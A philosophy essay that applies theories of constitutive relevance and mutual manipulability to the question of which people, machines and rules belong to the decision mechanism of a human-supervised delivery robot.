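# Constitutive Relevance and the Boundaries of Human-Machine Decision Mechanisms

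## The question and the two theories it joins

Constitutive relevance is the relation between the working of a part and the behaviour that the part helps to make up. Combustion in a car's engine is constitutively relevant to the car's acceleration, but the swinging of its mud-flaps is not. Philosophers of science have been devising tests for this relation since the early 2000s, mostly to determine which cells and molecules belong in neuroscience's explanations of things like a memory or a movement. In moral philosophy, one influential theory holds that a person's responsibility for an action depends on the mechanism that produced it. The theory was first applied to individual people. When people, software and company rules produce an action together, applying it requires deciding which of them the mechanism includes. The tests from the philosophy of science are an obvious candidate for deciding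 this, though they may not be the right one.

Later sections return to the following constructed case. A delivery robot reaches a kerb. Its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) report a gap in the traffic. A planner, the software module that chooses the robot's next move, compares the gap with a threshold and proposes to cross. A remote operator then receives a message with a request to press "go". The company may also have a timeout rule, which lets the robot proceed if the operator does not respond within a set time. A logger records all of this. Months earlier, a manager set the planner's threshold. The robot crosses and injures a cyclist.

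Which of these belong to the mechanism that produced the crossing? Most people would include the camera, the lidar and the planner but exclude the logger, although it was inside the robot and running the whole time. The manager's action may have decided the outcome, but it took place in an office long before the crossing. If the timeout rule applied, the operator did nothing. It is also hard to say where the rule is located.

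### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They are compatibilists, meaning that they think people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has a complete causal explanation. They require more than older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume, who thought it enough that an action came from the person's own desires and no outside force compelled it. The acts of someone with a severe mental disorder can also meet that condition, but few of us would hold that person responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process, or mechanism, that led to the action. A person has what they call guidance control if that mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

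Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain the first condition with an agoraphobe who does not go into the street to help someone in trouble. She accepts that she ought to help, but her phobia keeps her from acting on that reason. A mechanism need not respond to every reason to meet this condition. Fischer and Ravizza ask for "moderate" responsiveness, meaning that a person given strong reasons to act otherwise would recognise them and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances.

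Brainwashing shows why the second condition is needed, since a brainwashed person may respond quite well to reasons that are someone else's. To own a mechanism is to have taken responsibility for it. That involves seeing that your decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to you because of those effects, and basing both views on evidence. According to the summary in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), people take responsibility for a kind of process, so they don't need to do it again for each act. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, and cannot blame it afterwards.

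Fischer and Ravizza ask what a person would have done in other circumstances to find out about a disposition of the mechanism that actually operated. They do not require that the person could have brought those circumstances about. Their test keeps the mechanism the same while varying the reasons, so applying it takes some idea of what the mechanism includes. For example, a man might act under a powerful drug. If the drug's action on his brain is part of the mechanism, the mechanism does not respond to reasons. If the mechanism includes only his ordinary deliberation, and the drug is a surrounding circumstance, the same man counts as responsive. The first description is plainly better, and with a single person common sense usually gets this right without any theory.

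### From persons to systems

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of the campaign organisation Article 36 coined it when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons (Wood 2026). The principle is that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain responsible for them. Its proponents fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Putting a person "in the loop" does not by itself close the gap. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that an operator who lacks the information to judge a system's recommendation may not know when to intervene, in which case we cannot fairly hold the operator responsible for intervening or failing to.

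Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended guidance control to give a stricter account of "meaningful". Fischer and Ravizza had mainly considered mechanisms within one mind or brain. Some philosophers of mind, following Andy Clark and David Chalmers, hold that a mind can extend into the tools a person relies on. If we likewise treat an autonomous system as "part of the decision-making mechanisms through which human agents carry out actions", the two conditions can apply to people and machines together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer no test for when a device, a person or a rule is part of such a mechanism, though they may not have needed one to lay down design requirements.

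The first condition becomes *tracking*. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. One of the examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well on new pictures, but sorted them by the snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the difference between the animals.

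On this account, the system may track the reasons of any relevant human, such as an operator, a designer or a legislator. Veluwenkamp distinguishes two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is a mental state that moves someone to act, such as the robot manager's desire for faster deliveries. A normative reason is a fact that really counts for or against an action, as a cyclist's approach counts against crossing even if nobody has noticed her. Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track normative reasons, because individual responsibility depends on sensitivity to them. This reading is hard to reconcile with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own verdicts. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, since the weapon serves her reasons, even though they are bad ones.

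The ownership condition becomes *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. For a system, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for its effects. Suppose the robot's engineers know that the lidar misses thin objects but assume that the manager answers for any accident, while the manager accepts that role but thinks the lidar detects everything. Then nobody satisfies the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

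Both conditions depend on what the mechanism contains. Suppose that the sensors and planner cannot pick out a cyclist at dusk but an attentive operator with a video feed can. A mechanism made up of only the sensors and planner does not respond to the cyclist's presence, but one that includes the operator does, at least when the operator has to press the button. With the timeout rule, whether it responds depends on how often operators look up in time. For tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the relevant person to understand and endorse the mechanism behind the action. One cannot check whether the manager understands the mechanism without saying whether it is a threshold in a planner or the whole arrangement of planner, timeout and overworked operators. Tracing is looser in another respect, since it reaches people in the system's design history whether or not they were part of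 what happened at the kerb.

Wood's thermostat example shows the same dependence. Wood argues that a person can have meaningful control by setting limits in advance, even with no say once the system is running. When he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and it later turns the heating on and off, he counts the adjustment as his own. He then imagines a cleverer thermostat that cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when a colleague who is ill and must not get cold comes to visit. The thermostat fails to track his moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood thinks that it is still under his control and that he has simply failed in a duty, perhaps by forgetting. This is a fair objection to tracking if the mechanism is the thermostat alone. If the mechanism also includes the man who sets it each morning, it could have responded to the colleague's illness, and the objection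 loses much of its force. The manager's threshold is the same kind of setting.

### Mechanisms, components and causes

The "new mechanists" are philosophers of science who, from the 1990s on, reacted against the idea that explaining something means deriving it from laws. They saw that biologists mostly explain by finding mechanisms, and tried to define what a mechanism is. Stuart Glennan gave perhaps the first definition in 1996, describing a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to causal laws. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of its component parts".

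The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that most of the field has since settled on a minimal definition. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon, which is usually a behaviour or a process that turns an input into an output. The minimal definition drops the requirements of regularity and function, so a crossing that goes wrong once, in a way that serves nobody's purpose, can still have a mechanism.

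The definition doesn't specify which entities to include; that depends on the phenomenon being explained. A car has an engine, a fuel tank, mud-flaps and windscreen wipers, but of these only the engine and the tank are components of the mechanism by which it accelerates. The wipers are components of the mechanism that keeps its windscreen clear. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there is "no mechanism of the worm". Likewise, there is no mechanism of the car or the delivery robot as such, only mechanisms for the things they do, such as the robot's crossing and steering. A mechanism can also extend beyond the surface of one object. The mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to another includes both cells. Being in another building therefore doesn't by itself rule out a remote operator as a component.

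Components differ from causes, though people commonly cite both to explain what happened. A roundworm backs away when touched on the head. The touch causes the retreat, while the firing of certain neurons and the contraction of certain muscles are steps in it. Craver and colleagues distinguish components from causes with an argument borrowed from David Lewis. A cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. Saying a sentence, for example, does not cause you to say its first half. So a neuron's firing can cause the next neuron to fire, but it cannot cause the whole retreat of which it is a part.

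Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, draw the contrast between causes and components as Craver first drew it in 2007. Causes and effects do not overlap in space and time, and effects depend on causes but not the reverse. Components overlap with the phenomenon, and the dependence runs both ways, so changing either one changes the other. Craver, Glennan and Povich have since revised this picture and now describe a component as something that lies on the causal path between a phenomenon's input and its output.

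If the crossing starts when the robot reaches the kerb and ends on the far side of the road, the manager's decision about the threshold, made months earlier, looks like a cause of the crossing. The planner compares the gap with that threshold during the crossing, so the comparison looks like a component. The logger is harder to classify because it also operates within the place and time of the crossing. Neuroscientists have the same problem with blood flow in the brain, which rises when people perform a cognitive task. Craver argued that preventing the rise does not prevent people from performing the task, so the rise accompanies the thinking without contributing to it.

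That argument needs a clean experiment, real or imagined. A falling barometer predicts a storm. To find out whether it causes the storm, we could push the needle down by hand and see whether the weather changes. Lowering the region's air pressure would be a useless test, because that would move the needle and might also bring on the storm by a separate route. Pushing the needle is an *ideal intervention* on the barometer with respect to the storm, meaning a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first. The notion comes from James Woodward's 2003 work on causation. He also requires that the change override whatever normally sets the first variable, and that it not coincide with other causes of the second.

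The same kind of test applies to the robot. To learn whether the lidar matters to the planner's proposal, an experimenter can feed the planner a false lidar reading and leave everything else unchanged. Cutting the power to all the sensors would not work, since a change in the proposal might then be due to the camera. Such experiments are feasible between separate modules, but they raise a problem between a whole and its parts, since it is hard to see how anyone could change the crossing without directly changing something it consists of. Critics have strongly criticized Craver's original test on this point, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists constitutive relevance among the field's open controversies.

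### How far the two literatures have met

The closest approach in research on human control is Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). They call a human's role in a decision process constitutive if the process can produce no output without that human's contribution, and corrective if the process produces an output by default but the human can prevent, change or override it. In the robot example, an operator who must press "go" has a constitutive role, however mechanically he presses it. Under the timeout rule, the same operator's role becomes corrective, provided that a refusal would still stop the robot. Baum and Laux note that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process. Their example is an autonomous car that needs human confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own routes, so the driver's role is constitutive for lane changes and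 corrective for routes.

Baum and Laux use "constitutive" to mean necessary for the output. They cite Fischer and Ravizza as well as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but none of the new mechanists, who do not require a component to be necessary. A person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so neither is necessary. Craver and colleagues still count both as components. If the robot's camera and lidar can each detect a gap without the other, neither is necessary for detecting it, but both would count as components in the mechanists' sense.

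Philosophers have applied the mechanists' tests to people using machines, though to settle where thinking takes place and not who is in control. Baumgartner and Casini mention Smart's (2022) argument that a wearable holographic device and its holograms are components of a person's cognitive process when that person uses them to predict protein structures. Smart relied on the 2021 version of the test, which Baumgartner and Casini reject. Writers in both literatures have thus drawn on the idea of the extended mind, some to bring machines within the reach of responsibility and others to try out their criteria.

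A few topic searches of the web and preprints found no published work that applies constitutive relevance to meaningful human control. The searches were limited and did not pair names from the two groups (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci or Veluwenkamp with Craver, Glennan or Kaplan), so a relevant paper may exist. The delivery robot, the use of the mechanists' tests on it, and the verdicts on its operator, logger, timeout rule and manager are original to this discussion, and citing philosophers for the tests does not imply that they endorse these additions. The argument's weakest point, also original, is the assumption that mechanisms in Fischer and Ravizza's sense are similar enough to mechanisms in Craver and Glennan's sense that a result about the second kind tells us something about the first.

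## How the choice of phenomenon fixes what can be a part

We cannot determine whether the remote operator belongs to the mechanism until we specify what the mechanism does. Stuart Glennan made this point in 1996, and philosophers sometimes call it Glennan's law, although the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had argued for it in the early 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim is central to much of the literature on mechanisms.

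The roundworm that backs away from a touch illustrates the law. Craver and colleagues count as components not only the neurons and muscles but also the receptors and sodium ions that the neurons need in order to fire. The worm also needs its gut to survive, but the gut does nothing in the retreat and would be a component only if we had asked how the worm digests its food. Craver and colleagues compare a mechanism without its activities to a stopped clock. We say that a stopped clock has parts only because we picture it running and work out which pieces would matter to that.

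"Component" is therefore an incomplete word, rather like "taller", and the question "is the operator a component?" has no answer until someone completes it.

### An acting system or a process

Mechanists have described phenomena in two ways, which lead to different boundaries. In Craver's 2007 book, a phenomenon is a system, S, doing something, which he writes as ψ (psi). The worm is S and its turning is ψ. S contains parts, the Xs, each with an activity φ (phi), such as a neuron and its firing. Marie Kaiser and Beate Krickel likewise suggested that a phenomenon is generally an object engaged in some process, event or state.

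This works for worms, whose skin marks their boundary. For the delivery robot, someone first has to specify what S is. If S is the robot, the operator is excluded before anyone runs an experiment, since he is in another building, while the logger remains a candidate because it is inside the casing. If S is the robot together with its operator, he is a candidate again, but only because someone defined S to include him. Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky have raised a similar objection to using Craver's 2007 test to find the boundaries of the mind.

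Some mechanisms also have no S. Craver and colleagues give the examples of a riverbank eroding and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue, which are processes that no object performs. They suspect that being embodied in an object is a matter of degree. A crossing that depends on a robot, a data link and an office seems to lie somewhere in the middle.

Craver and colleagues prefer a description that drops S and keeps only the causal path from input to output, which for the worm runs from the touch to the backward movement. The endpoints mark where the process begins and ends and are not components. Craver and colleagues also give up the parthood condition, the older requirement that a component lie inside S. As the philosopher Bert Leuridan had pointed out, this requirement adds nothing if S is just a name for all the relevant parts taken together.

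This description includes the operator without any special argument. If the robot's arrival at the kerb leads to a message, the message leads him to press "go", and the press sets the robot moving, then the process runs through him wherever he sits. But somebody has to choose the endpoints, and the choice affects what can be a component. If we take the planner's proposal as the input instead of the arrival at the kerb, the camera and lidar have finished their work before the process starts, so they become earlier causes rather than candidate components. "The robot crosses" and "arrival at the kerb leads to arrival on the far side" also admit different candidates, so the two descriptions are not quite interchangeable for the robot, although the Stanford Encyclopedia treats them as if they were. The advantage of the process description is that it turns a dispute about the boundary into a dispute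 about two events, and people can state and date events more easily than they can agree on the outline of a system.

### Three phenomena in the robot case

An inquirer might want to explain at least three things about the robot.

One phenomenon is *this crossing on this day*, a single event that began when the robot reached the kerb and ended on the far side, and during which the cyclist was hurt. Another is *the robot's capacity to cross*, which it exercises at many kerbs with different operators on duty, and which includes waiting when it should. The third is *the firm's practice of authorising crossings*, which takes in information such as delivery targets and near-miss reports and gives the whole fleet permission to cross under certain conditions. The table shows which people and things are candidate parts of each. A candidate may still fail the tests for being a component.

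| | This crossing | The robot's capacity to cross | The firm's practice of authorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar, planner | Candidates | Candidates | Only as parts of the robots |
| Operator | Candidate if he pressed "go" | Candidate, as whoever is on duty | Candidate |
| Software that halts the robot after a refusal | No, it did not run | Candidate | Candidate |
| Timeout rule | Candidate if the time ran out | Candidate | Candidate |
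| Logger | Inside the robot, but not on the path | Inside the robot, but not on the path | Candidate if staff use the logs to revise the rules |
| Manager setting the threshold | Earlier cause | Earlier cause | Candidate |

The manager is the clearest case of someone who counts as a part or not depending on the phenomenon. Her decision is an earlier cause of this crossing. It is also an earlier cause if the phenomenon is the general capacity, because every exercise of that capacity begins at a kerb after she has decided. The same decision falls inside the process only when we ask how the firm authorises crossings, where it comes between the near-miss reports that reach her and the permissions that the robots act on.

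Nobody refused on the day of the accident, so the software that halts the robot after a refusal played no role in the crossing. It is still a good candidate for part of the capacity, because a robot that could not stop when told to would have a different capacity. Someone who studies only the accident will leave out safeguards that were not triggered, while someone who studies only the capacity may include safeguards that did nothing for this cyclist.

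Changing the phenomenon also changes a thing's role, not just whether it counts as a part. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* (2001) builds on the philosopher Robert Cummins's idea that an item's role is the capacity we cite when explaining what a system containing it can do. In the crossing, the operator's role is to release this robot. In the firm, his role might be to apply the manager's policy, or to catch the cases the policy handles badly.

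Craver and colleagues worked out their account for particular events and say it has yet to be extended to types of event, so it fits this crossing best. To apply it to the capacity and the practice, we have to treat a long run of crossings as instances of one kind, which means deciding which crossings are alike.

### The objection that boundaries follow interests

If the parts depend on the phenomenon, and we choose the phenomenon, then the boundary between the mechanism and everything else seems to depend on us. Craver (2009) raises this worry himself in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, where he discusses Richard Boyd's theory that a natural kind, such as a species or a disease, is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. If the theory works, we can settle disputes about classification by looking for mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster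 Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give examples from psychiatry. If schizophrenia turned out to rest on two kinds of mechanism, psychiatrists should split it into two disorders, and if major and minor depression rested on one, they should lump them together.

Craver objected that lumping and splitting require us to know already when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He argued that both decisions unavoidably depend partly on convention. It is hard to decide what to include, and also how much detail to use, because two mechanisms may look alike in a rough description and different in a fine one. Causes and mechanisms also do not always match. As Onishi and Serpico retell the argument, different causal histories lead to the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection, while in late-stage syphilis one cause gives rise to different mechanisms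 depending on the context. Doctors may sort cases by their origins to prevent disease, and by what is going on in the patient now to treat it.

Whether two of the robot's crossings share a mechanism depends on how finely they are described. If the operator pressed "go" in one and the time ran out in the other, a rough description gives both the same mechanism: the sensors report a gap, the planner proposes to cross, permission arrives, and the robot goes. A finer description gives them two mechanisms, only one of which contains a human act. A firm that uses the rough description can truthfully state that all its crossings went through the same approval process. Someone who wants to know how often a person approved a crossing has to count the two kinds separately.

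In a 2013 paper Craver extended the argument to functions. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, take him to hold that there are only causal relations in the world. On this view, when we say that the heart's function is to pump, we pick out one of the many things it does because it helps explain something that interests us, such as the circulation. The heart also makes a noise and gives off heat. Craver nonetheless holds that mechanisms really are organised in levels, with parts below the wholes they make up. Dewhurst and Isaac think that these two views are incompatible, because the function we give an item decides which of its features count as parts one level down. If functions depend on our perspective, the levels do too.

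Their argument seems right for at least one feature of the robot case. Relative to the crossing, the operator is on the same level as the planner, since both contribute steps to one process. Relative to the firm's practice, he is on the same level as the whole robot, and the planner is a part of the robot. A human supervisor may be "above" a machine in authority, as people often say, but the levels of a mechanism don't show this.

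Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, agrees that we have to pick out the behaviours we explain, rather than finding them already marked out in the world. Her main complaint is about what makes something a good part, and it stands even if everyone agrees on the phenomenon. Neuroscientists explain how a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter, the chemical signal between nerve cells, by describing channels in its membrane, the sodium that flows through them and the small sacs that release the chemical. Franklin-Hall offers a rival explanation that divides the cell into four big chunks from one end to the other. A signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the neurotransmitter comes out. Every statement in this explanation is true and the relations between the chunks are causal, but nobody would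 accept it as an account of how the cell works.

Franklin-Hall then applies the mechanists' criteria to the quarter-neurons, and they pass. We can detect their properties with various instruments and manipulate them to change other things, and they exist in healthy cells. She also considers a stability requirement, that a part keep its relevant properties wherever the whole keeps its behaviour, but a quarter-neuron meets it as well as a channel does. The quarter-neurons also pass Craver's 2007 test, which requires, roughly, that changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. She compares simply accepting the parts that scientists accept to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. She concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete, not that it is wrong.

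The quarter-neuron problem also arises for the robot. An investigator might treat "the approval stage" as one part, made up of the operator, his screen and the timeout clock. Tampering with this stage changes whether the robot crosses, and the robot's arrival at the kerb changes the state of the stage. The stage therefore passes the mutual manipulability test, even if the operator was asleep and the timeout alone determined whether the robot crossed. It would be true that the approval stage was a component, but quite misleading to treat that as evidence that a human took part.

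### Whether the phenomenon settles the rest

The usual reply to the first part of the objection is that our interests determine which phenomenon we ask about, but not what is relevant to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the default view among mechanists is that once we have specified a phenomenon, there is an objective fact about what is relevant to it. Someone may be interested in a kidney because it helps control blood pressure, or in an engine valve because it is noisy, but neither fact depends on anyone's interest in it.

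The history of the heart supports the reply better than Dewhurst and Isaac's use of it suggests. They cite it to show how an assumed function guides the search for parts. Galen, the ancient physician, thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and looked at its muscles. But Galen and Harvey differed in more than their interests. Blood does not seep through the central wall of a healthy adult's heart, so the wall does not do what Galen said it did.

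There are similar facts in the robot case. Suppose the operator pressed "go" two seconds after the clock had run out, when the robot was already in the road. The firm might want him to have been part of the mechanism that set it moving, and he might want the opposite, but he is irrelevant to its departure because he acted after it had left. Agreeing on the phenomenon therefore does rule things out, including things that a powerful party would like to include.

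However, this reply works only for a fully specified phenomenon. The label "the crossing" doesn't settle the boundary, because it leaves open where the process starts, how much detail the output includes and whether a crossing after a timeout is the same kind of thing as one after a button press. If the output is "the robot reaches the far side", the logger makes no difference. If the output is "the robot reaches the far side and the firm has a record of it", the logger is a candidate part. Most of the disagreements that interests could produce become disagreements about such details, which is still progress because the details can be inspected.

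The reply also fails to answer Franklin-Hall, because the quarter-neurons are in fact relevant to the release of neurotransmitter. Mechanists can respond with Herbert Simon's idea that many systems divide into clusters whose members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. Algorithms now exist that look for such clusters. A cut through the middle of a nerve cell's membrane separates things that interact strongly, which is a reason to prefer the channels. The reason isn't conclusive, because a description that ignores the clusters can still be true. The idea works better on the approval stage. The operator and the timeout clock barely interact, since the clock runs whatever he is doing and only a press of the button stops it. That is a good reason to split them and ask about each separately. Engineers also build robots out of modules that exchange a few kinds of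 message, so the boundaries between parts are often easier to find than in a cell. A planner consisting of a single trained network that turns camera images into steering commands would have fewer such boundaries.

People also revise the phenomenon as they learn about the mechanism, so they can't always fix the phenomenon first. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe this circle in research on self-control. In one task people must hold back a key press when a stop signal appears. In another they must press a button on the opposite side from an object they see, overriding the urge to respond on the same side. Psychologists take both tasks to measure the ability to inhibit a response. To check, they look for a shared mechanism in the brain. But to say whether the two mechanisms are the same, they have to decide which differences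 matter, and for that they need an idea of the ability they are studying. Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, and expect researchers to make progress through small adjustments to both their idea of the ability and their account of the mechanism. Someone who wonders whether the robot exercises one capacity or two when it crosses in daylight and at dusk faces the same circle.

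### Choosing a phenomenon for an accident inquiry

The cyclist's injury doesn't determine which of these choices is correct for an inquiry into it. Investigators usually start with an end state, here an injured person, rather than with an input and an output. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when the phenomenon is the end of a causal process, the mechanism responsible for it is most naturally the history that produced it. That history has no obvious beginning. It includes the manager's decision, but also the purchase of the lidar and the design of the road, so the investigators have to choose a starting point to give the mechanism a boundary.

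The facts limit which phenomena an inquiry can choose to explain, because a phenomenon has to exist to have a mechanism, and investigators can easily be wrong about whether it does. Suppose they set out to explain why the robot decided to cross in front of the cyclist, but the logs show that neither sensor ever registered her. Then the robot made no such decision. Its planner chose to enter a gap that its data represented as empty, and the investigators now have to explain why the gap looked empty. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this kind of revision "reconstituting the phenomenon" and regard it as a normal part of finding out how something works.

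The purpose of the inquiry narrows the choice further. If the robot crossed exactly as it had a thousand times before, the mechanism for crossing cannot by itself explain why this crossing hurt someone, so the investigators need to study the robot's capacity to cross safely and the limits of that capacity at dusk. They also need this capacity as a standard for identifying malfunctions, because a thing malfunctions only relative to what it is supposed to do. The philosopher Justin Garson goes further and holds that a mechanism for a phenomenon must in some sense owe its existence to selection for producing that phenomenon. On this view there was no mechanism for the collision, only a failed mechanism for crossing. The minimal definition lets us look for a mechanism for each, which seems better when investigators want to know what happened as well as what went wrong.

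A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the fleet therefore needs to explain the robot's capacity, while a court deciding whether the manager was careless needs to explain the firm's practice. One choice of phenomenon can be clearly better than another for answering a given question, but no choice is correct for the accident apart from any question. Whether the phenomenon may be chosen on moral grounds is a harder question, and the answer depends on what responsibility requires.

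Some choices of phenomenon are bad because they stipulate what the inquiry was meant to find out. If people disagree about the manager's part in the injury, an investigator who starts the process at the kerb rules her out as a component, and no test of the robot could show otherwise. A sensible precaution is to vary where the process starts and ends and see which findings stay the same. The operator who pressed "go" in time is a candidate under all three phenomena, and the manager under only one. This doesn't make him more to blame than she is. An investigator who starts at the kerb can still blame the manager, but only for causing the crossing, because that starting point excludes her from the mechanism.

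## Mutual manipulability and the objection that its experiments are impossible

After choosing a phenomenon, an inquirer has a list of candidate parts but still needs a way to tell which of them matter. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability (MM), which was dominant among philosophers of mechanism for years. A part passes, as Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons did, if changing the part changes the whole and vice versa. Neuroscientists seem to run experiments in both directions all the time, so the test seemed to describe good practice. Several critics then argued that half of the experiments it requires are impossible.

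### The criterion

As Craver and colleagues restate the 2007 test, three conditions together suffice to show that the φ-ing of a part X is constitutively relevant to the ψ-ing of a system S:

1. X is part of S.
2. In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. In those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The changes in conditions 2 and 3 have to come from ideal interventions, and Craver gives a formula for each direction:

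- **CR1 (bottom-up):** when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- **CR2 (top-down):** when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

Here f and g are whatever functions link the two variables. Suppose φ is the length of the traffic gap that the robot's lidar reports, and ψ is whether the robot crosses. If the robot crosses whenever the reported gap is six seconds or more, f maps a reading of eight seconds to "cross" and a reading of four seconds to "wait". An engineer can establish f by feeding the robot false readings. The function g gives the lidar reading we would find if somebody made the robot cross. It is less obvious how to establish g.

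The phrase about relevant conditions is presumably meant to exclude abnormal changes. Lead mud-flaps would slow a car down, but people who ask how cars accelerate aren't asking about cars with lead mud-flaps.

### Interference, stimulation and activation

Craver took the two directions from laboratory work. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) had already sorted the experiments into three kinds, using research on how rats and mice navigate. Much of that research concerns the hippocampus, a brain structure whose removal badly damages memory. Connections between nerve cells there grow stronger with use, an effect called long-term potentiation. It depends on NMDA receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that let calcium in when a chemical signal arrives while the cell is already active.

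*Activation* experiments are top-down: the researcher starts the whole behaviour and watches a part. In the early 1970s John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus while rats explored a maze. Certain cells fired in bursts whenever the rat was in a particular place and facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings. These recordings don't show that the cells help the rat to navigate, because the firing and the navigating might both be effects of something else.

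In *interference* experiments, which run from the bottom up, the researcher disables a part and observes the whole. In 1996, teams at MIT, Columbia and Caltech reported on mice that lacked the gene for one subunit of the NMDA receptor in only one region of the hippocampus. They tested the mice in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. Normal mice soon learned to swim straight to the platform, while the altered mice swam around at random. The altered mice's neural connections did not strengthen normally, and their hippocampal cells responded to larger and vaguer regions of space. But deleting a gene also damages cells, so the mice might have failed for a reason unrelated to the strengthening.

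*Stimulation* experiments, which Craver at first called additive, also run from the bottom up, but the researcher boosts the part. One version of a receptor subunit predominates in young mice and another in older ones. In 1999 a group bred adult mice that made more of the young version. Their neural connections strengthened as a young mouse's do, and they learned faster and remembered for longer than ordinary adults. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain an improvement, so this result addresses the doubt that the deletion experiments left. Craver argues more generally that each kind of experiment has a characteristic weakness that the other kinds can make up for.

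The 2007 book keeps this classification, which includes no purely observational experiments, according to *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a blog summary of the book. A brain scan is included because the researcher gives the subject a task, which activates the brain through its normal causal pathway. Craver also mentions a fourth kind of experiment, in which the researcher suppresses the behaviour of the whole and looks for changes in the parts, but he leaves it aside because neuroscientists rarely do it.

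### Sterile effects and background conditions

A test that ran in only one direction would count some side effects as components of the mechanism. For example, blood flow in the brain increases whenever a subject starts a mental task, so the increase passes the top-down test, but it fails the bottom-up test because blocking it doesn't stop the thinking. Craver calls this kind of side effect a sterile effect.

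The heartbeat fails in the opposite way. In a word-stem completion task, people see a list of words and later complete the beginnings of those words. Interfering drastically with someone's heart will affect their performance, so the heart passes the bottom-up test. But completing word stems doesn't normally alter the heartbeat, so the heart fails the top-down test. Craver classes it as a background condition, something the process needs but does not engage.

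In *Mechanistic explanation*, Schindler (2013) argues that the heart looks irrelevant because we already take the mechanism to be a cognitive one, which distinguishes completing a word from failing to complete it. If we asked instead why a person can complete word stems when a corpse can't, the heart would look like part of the answer. He infers that our interests determine which parts count as relevant and that the top-down test is redundant. The example does depend on a choice of contrast, as Craver would agree, but that doesn't make the test redundant. Someone who has settled on the cognitive contrast still doesn't know whether the extra blood flow contributes to the task, and has to block it to find out.

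A different difficulty seems more serious to me than Schindler's. A stressful version of the word task could quicken a nervous person's pulse, and a quicker pulse might affect the answers. The heart would then pass both tests, although few people would call it part of how we complete words.

### When a part passes only one test

Blood flow and the heartbeat each pass one test and fail the other, and Craver excludes both. Whether MM justifies these exclusions depends on its logical form, which the two sides interpret differently.

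Craver and colleagues hold that, on the 2007 book's account, a part is relevant if it passes both tests and irrelevant if it fails both. They add that the matter is indeterminate when a part passes only one. Baumgartner and Casini read the book as making a stronger claim, that a part is relevant if and only if it passes both tests, so failing either one excludes it. Craver and colleagues reply that their critics misplaced a negation, turning "neither test" into "not both tests". They can cite several passages in which Craver calls the criterion sufficient, and he also gave counterexamples to its being necessary.

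| Changing the part changes the whole | Changing the whole changes the part | Example | Weaker reading | Stronger reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hippocampus in navigation | Component | Component |
| No | Yes | Blood flow in a mental task | Undecided | Not a component |
| Yes | No | Heartbeat in word completion | Undecided | Not a component |
| No | No | Stomach in navigation | Not a component | Not a component |

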